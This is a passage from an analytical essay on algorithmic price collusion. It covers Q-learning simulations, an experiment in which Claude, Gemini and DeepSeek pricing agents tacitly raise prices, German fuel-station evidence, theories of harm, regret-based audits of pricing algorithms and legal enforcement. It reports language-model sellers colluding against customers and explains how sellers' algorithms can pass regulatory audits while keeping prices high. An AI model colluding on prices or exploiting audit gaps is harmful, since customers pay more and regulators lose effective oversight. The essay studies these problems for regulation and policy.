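Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, and $\pi^N$ and $\pi^M$ are the profits at the competitive and monopoly prices. If the four sellers averaged a profit of 0.14, the index would be $(0.14 - 0.08)/(0.20 - 0.08) = 0.5$.

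The index measures what sellers gain, which differs from what customers lose. With Lee's demand formula, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs customers about 0.66 per potential customer, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up, while the sellers together gain 0.48. The index can also miss a loss entirely. When Lee had four copies of a small GPT model set the prices, they drifted above the monopoly level, and the sellers captured none of the monopoly gain because too many customers left. Customers would probably have been better off with a perfect cartel charging the monopoly price.

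### Algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues started the current debate by letting simple algorithms compete in simulated markets. They used Q-learning, in which each seller keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the seller updates one entry:

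$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new result, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. In the main version, two sellers choose among 15 prices and remember only the previous round's prices. They choose at random at first and experiment less over time. Nobody tells them to cooperate, and they can't communicate.

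Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the average index ended up between 70% and 90%. The sellers had learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which couldn't punish, ended up close to the competitive price, as did sellers that gave little weight to future profit. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain through this kind of reward and punishment.

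In the middle of the range of settings, learning took 850,000 rounds, or 97 years for a seller that changes its price every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. Some researchers also doubt the result. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, report that one team re-examined the algorithm and found too little evidence that it systematically learns to collude, and that another traced similar prices to poor exploration.

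Language models need far fewer rounds. Lee gave small models from four companies a record of the last 20 rounds, space to write themselves short notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Within 200 rounds, markets with four Claude sellers captured 79% of the monopoly gain, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. These were each company's cheapest models with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

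### High prices without threats

Banning algorithms that retaliate would not be enough to solve the problem. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a model with two sellers. The first uses any algorithm with low external regret, meaning that no single price would have done much better against the rival's actual prices. The second looks for a profitable strategy against that algorithm. Prices end up well above the competitive level even if the second seller draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, and so can't react to anything.

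Suppose two sellers set prices each round from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the cheaper one gets all the customers, and supply costs nothing. Competition would bring the price down to about 0.05. But the second seller tosses a coin each round and charges either 1 or 0.50. The first seller learns that a price of 0.95 wins half the time and earns 0.475 a round on average, while a price of 0.45 always wins but earns only 0.45, so it charges 0.95. Customers pay 0.725 on average, and both sellers earn far more than they would under competition.

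Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices in this winner-takes-all market become competitive if both sellers instead use mean-based algorithms, a common kind of low-regret algorithm. The high prices come from combining a learner with a seller that exploits how it learns.

Ignoring rivals can also raise prices, though less reliably. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who estimate demand from their own prices alone. If these sellers experiment too little, prices can settle anywhere from near the competitive level to near the collusive one. Sellers who take rivals' prices into account earn more, and a market made up of them reaches the competitive price. Observing rivals made punishment possible in Calvano's simulations, but Wu and Zeevi's sellers look only one round ahead, so they have no reason to punish anyone. A regulator therefore can't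 predict high prices just from whether an algorithm observes its rivals.

### The German fuel stations

The main evidence from a real market concerns German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from price records. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), a summary of the same research also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil price shocks and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in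 the summer of 2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its margins were already about to change. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should affect its margins only through adoption. Headquarters might encourage adoption, such as by helping stations pay for the software. The researchers estimated headquarters adoption from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. The method would fail if the brands that promoted the software also did something else at the time that raised margins.

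Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. The pattern is better established than the exact size of the increase. The earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors gave 28% for two-station markets, a figure that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats. A talk by Ershov at the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gave 30% for markets with two or three stations.

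If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without rivals should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov report that in markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Immediate matching makes a price cut pointless, much as the punishments did in the simulations. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the companies.

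Some sellers, unlike these stations, will choose not to adopt a pricing algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could decide whether to use one. It found only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion, and adoption fell over time.

### Two stations and their supplier

Suppose two stations set prices by hand and each earns a margin of 10 cents a litre. The first adopts the software in January and the second in July, and from July on both earn 14 cents. This is like the tank with narrow valves, where it took both agents to cause the loss.

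On the counterfactual comparative account, the first adopter harms nobody until July. After that, each station harms drivers by the full 4 cents, because the margin would have stayed at 10 cents if either had kept setting prices by hand. So whether the first station harms anyone depends on a decision its rival made six months later.

It doesn't follow that drivers would get the 4 cents back if one station now switched its software off, because the other station's algorithm has already learned from the high prices. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a seller that stops using its agent and switches to a strategy with low external regret, which they take as a model of human pricing. If the seller earned no more than the median before, the market price falls to at most about

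$$\frac{\ln N + 1}{N}$$

of the monopoly price, where $N$ is the number of sellers. This is 33% with ten sellers but 85% with two. The result also assumes that the other agents keep their strategies. If they can adapt to the switch, the price may stay high however many sellers there are. So the first station's software may have been necessary for the increase even if removing it would no longer reverse it.

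On the historical account, the harm began in July, since drivers paid no more in February than in December. This suggests that the second adopter did the harm, though a version of the account based on causes would probably include the first as well. On a non-comparative account, the extra 4 cents harm only the drivers they leave badly off, and there may be few of them. A similar increase in rents could harm many tenants.

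If one company supplied the pricing software to both stations, then by the counterfactual test it harmed drivers as much as either station did, because they would have saved the 4 cents if it had sold nothing. If a competitor would have sold the stations equivalent software, the supplier can argue that drivers would have paid the extra 4 cents anyway, the same defence A's operator had when B was waiting to drain the tank. A contrastive account might compare the supplier's software with a version designed only to help each station respond to its own market.

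*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) describes how to detect whether sellers coordinated with the supplier when adopting its pricing algorithm. If they did, the adopters' average price should rise as more sellers adopt, and it should be higher than the non-adopters' price. If each seller decided independently, the adopters' average price should not depend on how many others adopted.

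The fuel margins look like the coordinated pattern, since they rose only when every station had adopted a pricing algorithm. But in Harrington's model, the supplier designs the pricing rule, and algorithms that had learned to punish each other could produce the same pattern without any agreement. Harrington also discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit about hotel pricing hired him after he began the study.

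Profits don't reliably show who raised the price. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers opened and settled at the highest prices, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, who charged a few cents less and won more customers. A rule that made sellers hand over their gains would therefore take more from the sellers who followed the price increase than from the Gemini sellers who led it.

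### Judging sellers by their regret

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that high prices harm consumers regardless of the pricing rule or learning algorithm behind them. That seems right about harm, but a regulation has to tell each seller what to do, and no seller controls its rivals' prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose judging each seller by its calibrated regret, also called swap regret:

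$$\max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\bigr]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in round $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in that round with the rivals' prices held fixed. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another, for example 7 whenever the seller charged 8.

This is stricter than external regret, which considers only a single price for all rounds. Suppose a hotel charges a high price on 50 weekdays and a low price on 50 weekend days, and its profit per day would be:

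| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Weekend day | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The hotel earns 8 from each pair of one weekday and one weekend day. No single price would have earned more than 7, so the hotel has no external regret. But if it had replaced the high price with the middle one, it would have earned 1 more every weekday, so its calibrated regret is 0.5 a day.

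A member of a cartel has high calibrated regret. In Lee's market, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price by charging 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if the others don't react. A seller that stays at the monopoly price therefore has a regret of at least 0.14 a round. The seller may answer that its rivals would have retaliated, but the test excludes retaliation because it holds their prices fixed.

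The coin-tossing seller fails too, although it threatens nobody. Its rival charged 0.95, so the seller could have charged 0.90 and earned that amount every round, instead of 0.25 on average. The rival passes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that if both sellers in a two-seller market have vanishing calibrated regret, the average price approaches the competitive level.

American courts don't treat tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, as illegal in itself. Hartline and colleagues quote a judge's explanation that courts can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. A limit on calibrated regret is close to such an order, and a seller can obey it whatever its rivals do. Obeying it need not require a completely new algorithm, because a standard procedure converts any algorithm with low external regret into one with low calibrated regret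 (Hartline 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

### How the audit works

For each round, the seller's algorithm logs the price, the sales and the probability it gave each possible price. The auditor uses this log to estimate how much would have sold at another price. To do this, the auditor takes the rounds in which the algorithm charged that price and divides the sales in each round by the probability of charging it. If that probability is 0.1, each sale counts ten times, which makes up for the rounds in which the algorithm charged a different price.

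The original audit works only if the algorithm charges every possible price at least occasionally, including prices the seller has good reason to avoid. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For prices the algorithm never charges, the auditor assumes whatever sales would make the seller's regret highest while still fitting the data. The resulting regret is called pessimistic calibrated regret, and the seller passes if it is low.

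Hartline and colleagues also show why a test of external regret would be too weak. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates the other into charging high prices in a large share of the rounds. Both sellers profit, and each seller's external regret approaches zero.

They call their test consequentialist because it evaluates the results of one run rather than the algorithm itself. But it counts only the seller's own profits and leaves out what customers lose.

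### High prices that pass

The auditor needs to know the seller's costs, but usually knows only a range. A seller passes if any cost in that range would give it low regret. Suppose that, at its rivals' current prices, a seller sells $20 - 2p$ units at price $p$, and each unit costs it 2. Its best price is 6, which earns $4 \times 8 = 32$. If it charges 7, it earns 30, so its regret is 2 a round. But 7 would be its best price if each unit cost it 4, so the seller passes if the auditor's range includes 4.

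In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range for their costs, but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. The algorithms had used the true cost throughout, so nobody had to lie for them to pass. The proposed remedy is for the regulator to investigate which costs are reasonable. This gives up some of the simplicity of a per se rule, which in American antitrust law forbids a practice without an inquiry into its effects.

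A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept both gaps, arguing that a regulator can't see into sellers' minds and that current law doesn't forbid such conduct.

Regret also doesn't distinguish a price that is too high from one that is too low. If the seller with a cost of 2 charged 5, it would earn $3 \times 10 = 30$ and have the same regret as at 7, although its customers would pay less. An auditor judging by regret would have to treat the two prices alike, even if they knew the cost exactly.

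Customers can lose even when every seller charges the competitive price. With two sellers instead of four, the competitive price in Lee's market would be about 1.47 instead of 1.33. If better software allowed two sellers to drive out the others, they could charge 1.47 and still pass a test against the competitive price. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that all the bidders in an auction can pass audits of their prices and regret while the other side of the market loses, and that the supplier of a model they share may gain. A regulator therefore needs a separate comparison to measure customers' losses.

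### Whether competition needs shared information

Some laws and proposals go further than an audit and try to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging any information. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that such rules could prevent algorithms from learning competitive prices. They define learning as generating valuable information if the learner earns more than any single action would have earned throughout. They prove that learners with low calibrated regret can't always avoid generating such information.

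In a simplified version of the proof, a learner chooses among three actions for 100 rounds. The actions pay 0.5, −1 and 0 in the first 50 rounds, and −1, 1 and 0 in the last 50. No single action earns more than 0 over all 100 rounds. To be sure of having no calibrated regret, the learner must choose the first action throughout the first 50 rounds, since the payoffs might never change. This earns 25. After the change, it can choose the first action at most 25 more times, because otherwise it would have done better by choosing the third action every time it chose the first. It must choose the second action in the remaining rounds, so it earns at least $25 - 25 + 25 = 25$ in total. The full proof replaces the changing payoffs with a second learner that adapts gradually.

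This is a good argument against banning every implicit signal between algorithms, but a weaker one against narrower rules. The proof relies on specially constructed games, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that learners reach a Nash equilibrium in some games relevant to pricing. The theorem also concerns what sellers learn from their own results, so it doesn't justify letting a supplier pool rivals' confidential data. Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

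The theorem also matters for measuring harm. In the constructed games, the learners' average play stays away from every Nash equilibrium, so Hartline and colleagues question whether Nash equilibrium is the right standard for competition among algorithms. If it isn't, the zero point of Calvano's index may not be the price that independent learners would have charged.

### The but-for price

Courts need a similar benchmark to calculate competition damages. A cartel's customer can usually claim the overcharge, which is the actual price minus the price the customer would have paid without the infringement (the but-for price). With an overcharge of 4 cents a litre, a driver who bought 1,000 litres after July overpaid by €40. Courts generally hold cartel members jointly liable, so the driver can collect the €40 only once.

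Economists estimate the but-for price in several ways. They may compare prices before and during the infringement, which is similar to using a historical baseline but lets them adjust for changes in costs and demand. They may also look at similar markets without an infringement, or simulate competition, often using the Nash equilibrium as the outcome.

Other markets or sellers may be a poor comparison because pricing algorithms could affect them too. Harrington reports a study of apartment rents by Calder-Wang and Kim, who found that wider use of pricing software could raise rents even in buildings that didn't use it. Comparing the two groups of buildings would then understate the loss to tenants. Compared with others in the same market, buildings with the software also raised rents in booms and lowered them in busts, so some tenants may have gained at times.

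A simulation requires an assumption about what the sellers would have done instead. They might have set prices by hand, or bought separate algorithms that learned to keep prices high without an agreement, as in Calvano's simulations. Calculating the but-for price means removing only the infringement, so if tacit collusion is lawful, a defendant could argue that customers would have paid almost as much anyway. This is the adjusted-response comparison, which favours the seller for the same reason it favoured A.

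The overcharge also leaves out purchases that customers gave up. In Lee's market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs 0.66 per potential customer, but the overcharge on what customers still buy is 0.55.

### Where enforcement stands

Damages require an infringement, and two stations that separately adopt learning software have probably not committed one. According to Clark and Ershov, adopting such software unilaterally doesn't violate competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the algorithms then learn to keep prices high.

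The best-known American cases concern companies that supply pricing software to many competitors. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of landlords' non-public data. Private claims have had mixed results. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim brought by Las Vegas hotel guests.

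Legislatures have begun to regulate the software directly. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024, and Hartline and colleagues describe the ban as a per se rule that also excludes software that would promote competition. California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, was still a proposal when Hartline and colleagues discussed it in July 2026.

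Clark and Ershov report that in 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two possible changes to the law if evidence of collusion by algorithms grew. One would require companies that had broken competition law to prove that their algorithms did not contribute. The other would extend liability to outside software suppliers. Neither change would help the drivers at the two stations unless the law also treated learned price-matching as an infringement.
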